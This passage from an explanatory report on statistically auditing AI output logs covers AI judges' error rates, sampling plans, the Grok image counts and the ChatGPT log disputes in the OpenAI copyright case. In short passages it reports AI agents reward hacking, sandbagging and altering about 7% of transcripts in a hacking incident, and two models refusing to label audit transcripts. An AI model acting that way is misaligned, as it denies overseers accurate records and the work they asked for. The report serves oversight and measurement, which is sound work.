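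The method is more promising for high limits. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a tolerable failure rate of 25%. With this judge, the converted limit would be 28%, far above the 5% caused by false alarms. Even so, they find that estimating s and f greatly reduces the test's power. Their allowance for error in these estimates can also be too small when the calibration set contains few harmful outputs. If the AI flags all five of them, its estimated sensitivity is 100% and the variance term is zero, though an AI with a sensitivity of 55% would also flag all five 5% of the time. Lee and colleagues avoid a variance of zero by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts.

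Lee and colleagues show that an auditor can save labor by reusing error rates from another log if the judge treats harmful outputs the same way in both logs, and harmless outputs too, even when the harm rates differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. One AI judge had an s − f of 0.53 when grading biology answers from one model and 0.18 when grading another's. Dividing by 0.18 magnifies any mistake in the error rates more than fivefold. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the correction ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence.

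The correction can also mislead within a single log if the false-positive rate differs between its parts. In Yue's comments, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply depth according to human labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's labels, because deeper replies contain more second-person words. The textbook correction increased this false rise to 2.02 points. A company comparing its medical chatbot with its other products could make the same mistake.

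A safer way to use an AI judge is to start from a random sample of the log that people have labeled, and adjust the result with the AI's flags:

Estimate = harm rate in the human sample + λ × (AI's flagged rate in the whole log − AI's flagged rate in the sample)

If the AI judge flags a smaller share of the sample than of the whole log, the sample was probably cleaner than average, so PPI++ raises the estimate. It chooses the weight λ to minimize the variance. It needs no separate values for s and f, and in Fiedler's simulations its intervals stayed close to 95% reliable even with poor judges. But it saves only a modest number of human readings when harm is rare. With a judge that has 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, the earlier plan to estimate a 1% harm rate to within half a percentage point would need about 1,140 human readings instead of 1,320.

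### AI auditors on agent transcripts

The 98% and 5% in these examples are realistic for a strong AI auditor on one fairly easy task. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI models as auditors of transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. The transcripts came from MALT, a dataset from the AI evaluation organization METR, whose human reviewers had labeled some of them for misbehavior. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's earlier test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and a second dataset of risky behavior by agents working for real users.

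An auditor model can catch more misbehavior if it is allowed more false alarms, so the researchers compared the models at a false-positive rate of 5%. The strongest caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives figures of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. Researchers typically created the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning, so the auditors could catch spontaneous sandbagging at a quite different rate.

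OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%, this ratio implies that about 3% of transcripts contained misbehavior. If only 1% did, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models are not good enough when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The second conclusion seems right if misbehavior is common, but it is too optimistic for a limit of 1%, because a small error in the false-positive rate would swamp the estimate.

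Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. An auditor who uses AI reviewers needs a rule for handling refusals before sampling starts. The obvious choice is to have a person label those outputs, because counting a refusal as "harmless" would bias the result toward a pass.

### Counting Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, the social media platform X let users edit posted images with Grok, an AI tool made by xAI, and many used it to undress people in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates how many of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days were sexualized, using a random sample of 20,000. The researchers counted 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, those counts give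 about 3 million sexualized images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the estimate of 3 million sexualized images. An AI tool with an F1 score of 95% flagged 65% of the sample as sexualized. The 95% margin of sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images. The F1 score is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of all flags and all truly sexualized images, so it does not determine s and f separately. If the score holds for this sample, the true share was 59% if all the errors were false alarms and 72% if they were all misses. That is a range of 2.7 to 3.3 million images, about ten times as wide as the range from sampling error.

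The gap between the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65% and the New York Times's 41% probably has more to do with what each group counted than with mistakes by its AI models. The Center counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. For the Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson counted only images of women in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). They used two AI models on 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and arrived at a deliberately conservative 41%. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. That makes about 43% of all images, close to the newspaper's figure.

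For the images of children, sampling error is larger. With 101 in the sample, the exact method of testing every possible K gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,300 in the full set, assuming all the labels are correct. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes, and the corrected estimate would be about 18,700, which is below that range. A false-positive rate of 0.5% could account for all 101. A rate of 0.1% would barely change the estimate of 3 million sexualized images, because only the roughly one-third of images that were not sexualized can produce false positives.

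The manual check is therefore essential to the estimate for children. According to the organization's method note, an AI-assisted process identified these images, and people then checked that the person shown was clearly under 18. AI Forensics also combined AI with human review. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the group's images, about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger, and a manual search of those found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. That is about 0.15% of all the group's images, compared with 0.5% in the other study, though the definitions again differ.

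Checking flagged images by hand removes false alarms but can't find images the AI failed to flag. Requiring that a person be "clearly" under 18 also excludes borderline cases, so the count of 101 may well be too low. If the process caught only 80% of the sexualized images of children in the sample, and every confirmed case was correct, the estimate would rise from about 23,000 to about 29,000.

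## What if the log is incomplete, altered or counted in the wrong units?

A sample provides evidence only about the list it was drawn from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. If an AI system produced 10,100 outputs and the log has 10,000 of them, the other 100 cannot be in the sample, however large it is. Even if reviewers read the whole log, they would not know how many of the missing 100 were harmful.

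### Adding the missing outputs to the bound

The safest way to handle missing outputs is to assume that all of them were harmful. A clean sample of 294 from the log of 10,000 gives an upper bound of 99 harmful outputs. With 100 outputs missing, the bound becomes 199 in 10,100, or 1.97% instead of 0.99%.

Suppose the company still wants to certify that fewer than 1% of all its outputs, including the missing ones, were harmful. The table below shows how many logged outputs its reviewers would have to read, finding every one harmless, to certify this at a 5% false-pass risk.

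| Missing outputs | Most harmful outputs the log may contain | Outputs to read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 294 |
| 20 | 80 | 362 |
| 50 | 50 | 570 |
| 90 | 10 | 2,383 |
| 100 | 0 | 9,500 |
| 102 or more | none possible | no sample is enough |

This worst case can be much too pessimistic. If a server failure erased 100 outputs regardless of their content, the remaining 10,000 are a random selection from all 10,100, and so is any random sample of them. The bound would then be 100 in 10,100, barely worse than before. But if the company deleted 100 outputs because users had complained about them, the worst case is probably close to the truth. The company therefore needs evidence of why the outputs are missing, such as timestamps that match a known outage.

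When the missing share is far above the limit, the worst-case bound can't show that the harm rate is below it, so certification depends on whether the missing outputs resemble the logged ones. That question came up in the copyright litigation involving ChatGPT's logs.

### Deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversations but was deleting others, including "Temporary Chat" conversations and those users had asked it to delete. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep everything it would otherwise delete.

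OpenAI objected that the deleted conversations were few and could add little to the billions it had kept. The judge, Wang (2025), pointed out in *Order* that this assumes the deleted conversations are like the rest. Wang gave the example of a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If people delete conversations for reasons like that, the number kept is irrelevant. Wang asked both sides for a way to find out whether the deleted and kept conversations differed.

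OpenAI responded with a *Proposed Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) for two simple random samples of 5 million rows each, a size borrowed from Concord v. Anthropic. Each row would contain a prompt and ChatGPT's answer. The "Test Sample" would come from all rows that US consumers generated between April 14 and May 14, 2025, and the "Control Sample" from the same rows minus temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI would then count the prompts in each sample that contained the publishers' names, their web domains or the word "paywall."

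This is a weak test, because most rows in the Test Sample would be ones OpenAI normally keeps anyway. Suppose deleted and temporary chats make up 10% of all rows and mention the publishers twice as often as the others. If the Control Sample has 300 hits, the Test Sample would have about 330. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 25, so the test would find a statistically significant difference only about a fifth of the time. A sample of 5 million rows from deleted and temporary chats alone would have about 600 hits, which would make the difference clear.

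The weakness would have favored OpenAI, because under its draft the order to preserve data would end unless the publishers reported a difference. Searching only the prompts would also miss a user who pasted in the first lines of an article and asked for the rest.

Some version of the comparison took place. On May 29, 2025, Wang ordered the parties to begin sampling OpenAI's "30-day tables," which hold recent conversations in searchable form. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) confirm that OpenAI searched these tables, but the public version blacks out the results. It is unclear whether OpenAI used its two samples of 5 million rows, and the judge's question still has no public answer. Even a clear result would cover only one month in 2025, while the main dispute was about conversations from 2022 to 2024.

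### From 120 million conversations to 20 million

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations for that period, according to a memorandum by OpenAI (2025). OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then agreed to start with 20 million. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had estimated it would take about 12 weeks to prepare 20 million conversations and about 36 weeks to prepare 120 million. OpenAI's expert, the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, considered a sample of 20 million statistically valid, but the Times also wanted to show trends over time.

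Both sides had a point. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of outputs were relevant. If 0.006% of conversations were relevant, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 1,200 of them, which gives a relative margin of error of 5.7% for the whole two years. Divided evenly over 24 months, that is only 50 relevant conversations a month and a margin of 28%. A sample of 120 million would have 300 a month and a margin of 11.3%, as in the Concord sample. (It would also have 5 million conversations a month, so the publishers may have started from the Concord figure.)

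In October 2025, OpenAI offered to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that when one side controls the search, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. Under OpenAI's proposal, the publishers could not have measured the search's sensitivity.

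PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* describes the sample as random, covering December 2022 to November 2024 and leaving out business customers and those who use the API to build ChatGPT's models into their own software. The sample also leaves out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. At best, it can therefore support statements about the consumer conversations OpenAI still had, not about everything ChatGPT wrote in those two years.

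### Replacing lost conversations

The publishers chose the 20 million conversations from a list of metadata that OpenAI had given them. This was a good safeguard because OpenAI, which held the log, did not pick the sample. But OpenAI still had to retrieve the conversations, and the News Plaintiffs allege that it replaced about 10% of them. They say that more than a million had disappeared because OpenAI kept deleting data despite the order, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error." They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up live web pages.

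A million lost conversations are 5% of the sample. That is more than 800 times the highest estimate of the share of conversations that were relevant, so the worst-case bound is too loose to be useful. Adding replacements brings the sample back to 20 million but doesn't recover the lost conversations. This is presumably the sample in which OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs. If the lost million had contained such outputs at ten times the usual rate, the original sample would have contained about 35.

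Under the PCAOB's stricter standard for financial audits, an auditor who cannot examine a selected item should ordinarily count it as a deviation. An AI auditor could similarly count a selected output as harmful if the company cannot produce it. If two of the 294 outputs in the running example were unavailable and the rest harmless, the upper bound on harmful outputs in the log would rise from 99 to 210. Without such a rule, a company could pass by discarding records of harmful outputs, though the rule may seem harsh on a company that lost two records by accident.

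In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying. They still want to use the sample, but only for examples. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that a lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence."

OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that the publishers had based the motion on routine discovery practices. The publishers were still waiting for a summary-judgment ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US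 government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Another 88 million conversations

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld called "recently discovered" in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). The conversations predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

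The total matches the combined size of two datasets that the publishers describe in their motion, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023 and had already removed information that identified users.

OpenAI had resisted producing the 88 million, arguing that they were "non-representative," but it also told the court that they came from the same universe of conversations as the 20 million. Both statements can be true if OpenAI did not select the 88 million at random, but how it selected them is not public.

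This collection is therefore worse evidence than the court-ordered sample of how often ChatGPT copied articles between 2022 and 2024, even though it is more than four times as large. It better shows what ChatGPT could do before the filter, which a few clear examples may be enough to establish.

| Conversations or rows | Source | What they could describe |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples of 5 million rows (proposed) | US consumer chats, April 14 to May 14, 2025, with and without deleted and temporary chats | Whether leaving out those chats changed the hit rate that month |
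| 120 million conversations (requested) | Consumer chats, December 2022 to November 2024 | The chats OpenAI still had, with usable monthly trends |
| 20 million conversations (ordered) | The same period, without deleted, temporary, business and API chats | The consumer chats OpenAI still had, if the replacements did not distort the sample |
| 88 million conversations (ordered) | OpenAI's own collections from before the filter | Only those 88 million |

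### Withheld, altered and duplicate records

OpenAI fought the order for the 20 million logs partly on privacy grounds. In a letter to the court, it explained that its software removes details that identify a user but not other private information, such as medical details or confidential source code (OpenAI, 2025). The Times had raised similar concerns when it resisted handing over 82,150 of its own ChatGPT logs.

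Companies will often object to showing an auditor sensitive outputs, but withholding them could easily bias the result. If the definition of harm includes dangerous medical advice, for example, the outputs a company most wants to withhold may be the ones most likely to be harmful. It is better to let reviewers read them on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

If that is impossible, the company can remove the sensitive outputs from the log before the draw and treat them as missing. If it withholds 50 outputs and a sample of 294 from the other 9,950 contains no harmful ones, the worst-case bound is 149 harmful outputs in 10,000.

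Redacting parts of an output may prevent reviewers from recognizing the harm. OpenAI first produced the 20 million conversations in December 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. The judge called the result "unusable." OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January, but the publishers complained that it still hid some of their names and web domains, which made their searches less sensitive.

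A record can also be present but wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, found that AI agents had made small changes to parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The transcripts came from a single hacking incident, so the figure is not an estimate for agent logs in general. If 7% of a log might be altered and nobody knows which records, a worst-case upper bound on the harm rate cannot be below 7%. An auditor should therefore sample from a copy that the AI system could not have changed.

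The METR investigators also started with an incomplete frame. After they reported this, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a more complete set of transcripts, though it still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

Duplicate entries distort the harm rate even when no outputs are missing. Suppose an AI system produced 6,000 outputs, of which 90 were harmful, a rate of 1.5%. If a logging error records 4,000 of the harmless ones twice, the log has 10,000 entries and a harm rate of 0.9%, below the limit. The auditor should remove such copies before drawing the sample but keep identical answers to different users, because those are separate outputs.

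### Messages, conversations and users

N, K and n must be counted in the same unit, which the certificate should state. An output might be a message, a conversation, everything one user received or a complete run by an AI agent. The same log can have very different harm rates depending on the unit. In OpenAI's 2025 figures for ChatGPT, 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking.

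Suppose a log of 10,000 messages consists of 200 conversations with 50 messages each. If 99 messages are harmful and each is in a different conversation, the harm rate is 0.99% for messages and 49.5% for conversations. A certificate that fewer than 1% of messages are harmful would be true, even though almost half the conversations contained a harmful message.

A worse mistake is to draw whole conversations but count their messages as if the auditor had drawn each one separately. Suppose every message in one of the 200 conversations is harmful and all the other conversations are harmless, so 50 of the 10,000 messages are harmful. An auditor draws six conversations at random and reads all 300 messages in them.

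The sample of six conversations misses the harmful one 97% of the time. A sample of 300 messages drawn individually would contain no harmful messages only about 22% of the time. In the 3% of cases where the six conversations include the harmful one, 50 of the 300 messages are harmful, and the auditor would estimate that the log has about 1,667 harmful messages, more than 30 times the true number.

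With two such conversations, the log has 100 harmful messages and is exactly at the 1% limit. Six random conversations would miss both 94% of the time, far above the 5% false-pass risk an auditor might assume.

The hypergeometric distribution still works if the auditor counts conversations, with N = 200 and n = 6. If all six are harmless, the upper bound is 77 harmful conversations out of 200, or 38.5%. To rule out two or more harmful conversations with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read 155 of the 200, which is 7,750 messages.

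Harmful messages do not have to fill a whole conversation to cause this problem. For an estimated rate, drawing whole conversations multiplies the variance by about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of messages in each conversation and ρ measures how alike messages in the same conversation are. It is 1 if each conversation is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and about 0 if harmful messages are spread at random. With 50 messages per conversation and a ρ of only 0.1, the variance is 5.9 times as large, so 300 messages from six conversations are worth about 51 drawn individually.

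If the auditor draws messages individually from the whole log, the hypergeometric formula is exact no matter how the harmful ones are grouped. Reviewers can read the rest of a conversation for context, but they should label only the message that was drawn. If they label the whole conversation, long conversations will be overrepresented, because one with 50 messages is 25 times as likely to be drawn as one with two.

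Sampling individual messages works poorly when harm builds up gradually. A chatbot might encourage a delusion over 50 messages without any one of them meeting the definition of harmful. The right unit is then the conversation, even though reviewers have to read far more. For an agent, the right unit may be the whole run, since a series of harmless-looking steps can have a harmful result.

Litigants have also confused outputs with conversations. The 5 million records in Concord were pairs of a prompt and an output, while the 20 million in the OpenAI case are whole conversations, which contain up to 80 million pairs in total. In its letter, OpenAI applies the publishers' estimate that at most 0.006% of outputs were relevant to conversations instead. But if each conversation has four outputs and the relevant ones are all in different conversations, up to 0.024% of conversations are relevant.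 The sample would then contain up to 4,800 relevant conversations, rather than up to 1,200. Nearly all the conversations would still be irrelevant, as OpenAI says, but its figure of more than 99.99% would be slightly too high.

### Checking the log and the draw

An auditor cannot detect missing outputs from the log alone, so the most useful check is a count from another source. This count can come from billing records, the number of requests through a network gateway, or serial numbers assigned to outputs as they are produced. If the billing records list 10,100 outputs and the log has 10,000, at least 100 are missing.

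Duplicates can hide deletions even when the totals match, so the auditor can also draw a random sample of billing records and look for each output in the log. If all 294 sampled records out of 10,000 have a matching output, the auditor can say with 97.5% confidence that at most 122 outputs are missing. A clean sample of 294 from the log gives the same bound for harmful outputs. Together, the two bounds let the auditor say with at least 95% confidence that at most 244 outputs are harmful or missing, as long as the billing records are complete.

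The company should freeze the log before anyone knows which outputs will be in the sample. It can give the auditor a copy or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole log that changes if anyone edits a single character. A matching hash shows that the log has not changed since the company froze it, but not that it was complete or accurate then. In the OpenAI case, freezing the conversations before the publishers chose their 20 million would have prevented later deletions from affecting the sample.

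The random draw also has to be verifiable. A program can use a starting number, called a seed, to pick the sample, and anyone with the seed, the program and the frozen log can repeat the draw. But a company that chooses its own seed can try several in private and use the one that gives the fewest harmful outputs. For a log with 100 harmful outputs, each seed has about a 5% chance of giving a sample of 294 with none of them, so a company that knows which outputs are harmful has a better than even chance of finding such a seed within 14 tries.

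The seed should therefore come from a public source that the company cannot control, after the company has frozen the log. Election officials in Colorado roll ten-sided dice in public to choose the seed for their audits. An AI company and its auditor could do the same, or agree to use the numbers from a particular future lottery draw.

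## May the sample be extended after the first results?

An auditor may add outputs to a sample after seeing the first labels, but only under a rule that accounts for the extra chances to pass. In the running example, the auditor reads 294 of the 10,000 outputs and finds one harmful, so the log fails. A plan to read 464 outputs from the start would have allowed one harmful output. But if the auditor reads another 170 after the failure and passes the log if they are all harmless, the false-pass risk rises from 5% to 7.6%.

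### Two chances to pass

Suppose the log has 100 harmful outputs, exactly the 1% limit. The first 294 outputs sampled are all harmless 4.98% of the time, in which case the log passes at once. They include exactly one harmful output 15.2% of the time. When that happens, the next 170 are all harmless 17.2% of the time, so extending the sample adds 15.2% × 17.2%, or 2.6 percentage points, to the risk that the log passes.

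Each plan has a false-pass risk of 5% if the auditor uses it alone. But an auditor who extends the sample passes the log if it satisfies either plan, and the two plans pass different samples, so the risk is higher than 5%. If the auditor also allows a third chance, by reading up to 615 outputs and accepting two harmful ones, the risk rises to 9.4%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that with an unlimited supply of data, someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

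The risk of passing a bad log is 7.6% even when the first 294 outputs are all harmless, if the auditor would have extended the sample after finding one harmful output. The auditor's intentions matter, even though they don't change the labels, because the confidence figure describes how often a procedure passes bad logs, and the procedure includes what the auditor would have done with other results.

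An auditor who starts with a prior for K, the number of harmful outputs in the log, avoids this difficulty. Finding one harmful output in 464 gives the same posterior probabilities whether the auditor planned to read 464 or decided to along the way, but the result depends on the prior. Anyone who wants a guarantee without a prior needs a rule for extending the sample, and should write it down before reading any outputs.

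### A two-stage plan

The simplest valid rule fixes both stages in advance and divides the 5% risk between them. For example, reviewers could read 320 outputs and pass the log if none is harmful. If exactly one is harmful, they read another 228 and pass the log if those are all harmless. The log fails if they find two or more harmful outputs at any point. A log at the limit passes at the first stage 3.8% of the time and at the second 1.2%, for a total of 5.0%.

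| Plan | Chance that a log with 10 harmful outputs passes | Average number read for that log | Most outputs read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 294, none harmful | 74.2% | 294 | 294 |
| 464, at most one harmful | 92.4% | 464 | 464 |
| 320, then 228 if one is harmful | 91.5% | about 375 | 548 |

The two-stage plan passes clean logs almost as often as the 464-output plan, with about 90 fewer readings on average. Whatever the harm rate, it averages fewer than 410 readings, because at most about 37% of cases need the second stage.

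An auditor could also keep the first stage at 294 outputs, but that would use nearly all of the allowed 5% chance of error. The second stage would then need about 640 outputs instead of 170. Adding 26 outputs to the first stage therefore reduces the second by about 470.

### Checking after every output

Kato and Nakagawa extend this idea to a plan that can stop after any item. The auditor tests whether the deviation rate exceeds the tolerable rate. Rates just below and just above the tolerable rate are very hard to tell apart, so the plan puts an indifference zone around it, where either decision is acceptable. If the tolerable rate is 1% and the zone runs from 0.8% to 1.2%, the plan limits the risk of failing a population with a rate of 0.8% or less and the risk of passing one with a rate above 1.2%.

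A certificate from such a design must therefore state the harm rate at the top of the zone. The design does not limit the chance of passing a log with a harm rate of 1.1%. It can certify a rate below 1% only if the whole zone lies below 1%.

After each item, the auditor compares the share of deviations so far with a lower and an upper boundary. The population passes if the share is below the lower boundary and fails if it is above the upper one. Otherwise the auditor draws another item, if necessary until none are left. The boundaries are calculated from hypergeometric probabilities, starting with the first draw. At each step, the chance that a population at the edge of the zone crosses the wrong boundary for the first time is added to the chances from earlier steps. The boundaries are set to end sampling as soon as possible while keeping each total at or below 5%.

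Kato and Nakagawa estimated these probabilities by simulation. They tested the design on a made-up population of 100 items, and then on three real datasets, replaying each in 1,000 random orders. The last column below gives a rough calculation of the fixed sample size that would give the same two 5% risks.

| Dataset | Items | Deviation rate | Indifference zone | Average number read | Wrong decisions | Fixed sample |
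|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian audit records | 776 | 39.3% | 25% to 35% | 34 (4.4%) | 2.2% | about 170 |
| Company accounts, 2014 | 5,627 | 0.07% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 429 (7.6%) | 0% | about 3,000 |
| Company accounts, 2000 | 6,752 | 1.27% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 913 (13.5%) | 4.6% | about 3,300 |

The savings are large, especially when the deviation rate is far from the limit. The 2000 accounts were only just above the zone, and the number read varied from about 180 to 1,890 in the middle 80% of runs.

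The sequential design might save less for a company that only wants a certificate. For the 2014 accounts, a zero-acceptance plan could rule out a rate above 1.2% with about 240 items, compared with 429 for the sequential design. However, the zero-acceptance plan would pass those accounts only 84% of the time, while the sequential design passed them in every run.

When harmful outputs are rare, choosing the boundaries that stop soonest can also fail a log because of a single harmful output, which few people would accept as enough evidence. Suppose an AI log with a harm rate of 0.5% should nearly always pass. The design then fails a log if any of the first ten outputs is harmful, because that happens less than 5% of the time at that rate.

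Kato and Nakagawa's one-sided version avoids this because it allows early stopping only to pass a log, but it still uses up the allowed risk too quickly. In the running example, it would pass the log after 294 harmless outputs. If one of those outputs were harmful, the log could not pass until the auditor had checked 934. This is the wasteful two-stage plan described earlier. An auditor can improve on it by requiring a larger minimum sample, which the paper also allows, or by deciding in advance how much risk to allow at each stage.

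The boundaries for the company accounts came from 1,500 simulated orders, so simulation error could easily make a true risk of 4% or 6% look like 5%. For a yes-or-no label, a computer can calculate the risk exactly by tracking the probability of each running count, and a certificate should use that calculation.

### Confidence sequences

Both designs require the auditor to fix the stopping rule in advance. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a method that removes this requirement. A confidence sequence gives a range for K after each sampled output, and the chance that any of these ranges excludes the true K is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore look at the range as often as they like and stop for any reason.

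The method borrows a prior, though nobody has to believe it:

1. Before reading anything, the auditor gives every possible K a starting probability, called a working prior.
2. After each output, the auditor updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule.
3. For each K, the auditor divides the starting probability by the current one. A high ratio means that the labels have made that K much less plausible.
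4. The auditor rules out every K whose ratio has reached 20.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio for a given K is the chance of the observed labels under the whole prior divided by their chance if that K is true. If that K is true, averaging the ratio over all possible samples weights each sample's ratio by its chance under K. This cancels the denominator and leaves the chance of each sample under the prior. Those chances add up to 1, so the average ratio is 1 at every stage. By the same argument, the next output leaves the ratio unchanged on average, whatever has happened so far.

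The ratio for the true K thus behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt. By Ville's inequality, such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ruling out the true K, no matter how many times they look.

The number of outputs that must be checked depends heavily on the working prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a uniform prior for someone with no idea of the truth. In the running example, the chance of a clean sample of n under that prior is 1/(n + 1). After 294 harmless outputs, this chance is 0.34%, compared with 4.98% for a log with 100 harmful outputs. The first chance divided by the second is only 0.07, so K = 100 looks *more* plausible than at the start. This happens because half the log is harmful on average under a uniform prior, and a log with only 100 harmful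 outputs fits the clean sample much better. The ratio reaches 20 only after 932 harmless outputs.

The auditor can review far fewer outputs with a beta-binomial prior with parameters 1 and 999, which has a mean of 10 harmful outputs. The table shows when the auditor can rule out a harm rate of 1% or more.

| Harmful outputs found | Fixed plan | Confidence sequence, prior expecting 10 harmful | Confidence sequence, uniform prior |
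|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 294 | 321 | 932 |
| 1 | 464 | 610 | 1,186 |
| 2 | 615 | 852 | 1,398 |

With the better prior, the confidence sequence requires 27 more outputs than a fixed plan if the sample is clean, 146 more if one output is harmful, and 237 more if two are. In return, the auditor can continue if the sample isn't clean. A fixed plan requires the auditor to choose a single row before starting, while the confidence sequence covers all of the rows and those beyond.

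The 5% guarantee holds even if the prior is badly wrong, as long as the auditor chose it before seeing any labels. A bad prior only makes the ranges wider. They still shrink to the exact K once the auditor has read the whole log, so any log below the limit eventually passes if the auditor keeps reading. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes a method that always gives tighter ranges than the 2020 one.

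The stopping point also depends on chance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give two example runs, each with 650 items of one kind and 350 of another. Their method identified the majority after 61 draws in one run and 123 in the other.

### Election audits and the full count

Election officials already extend samples in this way. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines a risk-limiting audit as one that has a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong election result and cannot make a correct result wrong. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) reports on four early audits, the only ones its authors knew of at the time.

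In an election audit, auditors draw ballots at random and compare them with the announced result. If the evidence for that result is too weak, they draw more, and they can switch to a full hand count at any time. Huang et al. (2020), in *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, consider it reasonable to set a maximum sample size and count every ballot if the audit reaches it. *RiLACS* (2021) shows how to run these audits with confidence sequences.

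Abraham Wald's sequential test, an older tool, compares just two possibilities. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) writes it with hypergeometric probabilities for ballots drawn without replacement. For the AI log, the auditor could divide the probability of the observed labels if K is 10 by their probability if K is 100, and pass the log when this ratio reaches 20. Each harmless output raises the ratio by slightly less than 1% at first, so a sample with no harmful outputs passes after 326 outputs. The first harmful output divides the ratio by 10, and making up for it takes about 240 more harmless outputs.

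Wald's test is easy to explain and takes about as much reading as the confidence sequence with the better prior, but it is tuned to one alternative. If the log has more than about 40 harmful outputs, the ratio tends to fall as reading continues, even when the harm rate is well below the limit, so such a log may never pass without a full count.

In a risk-limiting audit, the full count protects a correct result from an unlucky sample. A complete reading could protect a log of AI outputs in the same way. If the review can end only in an early pass or a complete reading, a log with a harm rate below the limit cannot fail, provided the reviewers make no mistakes. But at two minutes per output, reading 10,000 outputs takes about 330 hours, or eight weeks for one person. A complete reading of the hundreds of millions of records in the Concord case is not feasible.

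The owner of a very large log therefore needs a different stopping rule, such as refusing the certificate if the log hasn't passed after 2,000 sampled outputs. This doesn't raise the risk of a false pass, because the limit can only cause refusals, but it does bring back false fails. A full reading is also less decisive for an AI log than for an election, because reviewers who miss a fifth of the harmful outputs in a sample will still miss a fifth when they read the whole log.

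### What auditing standards allow

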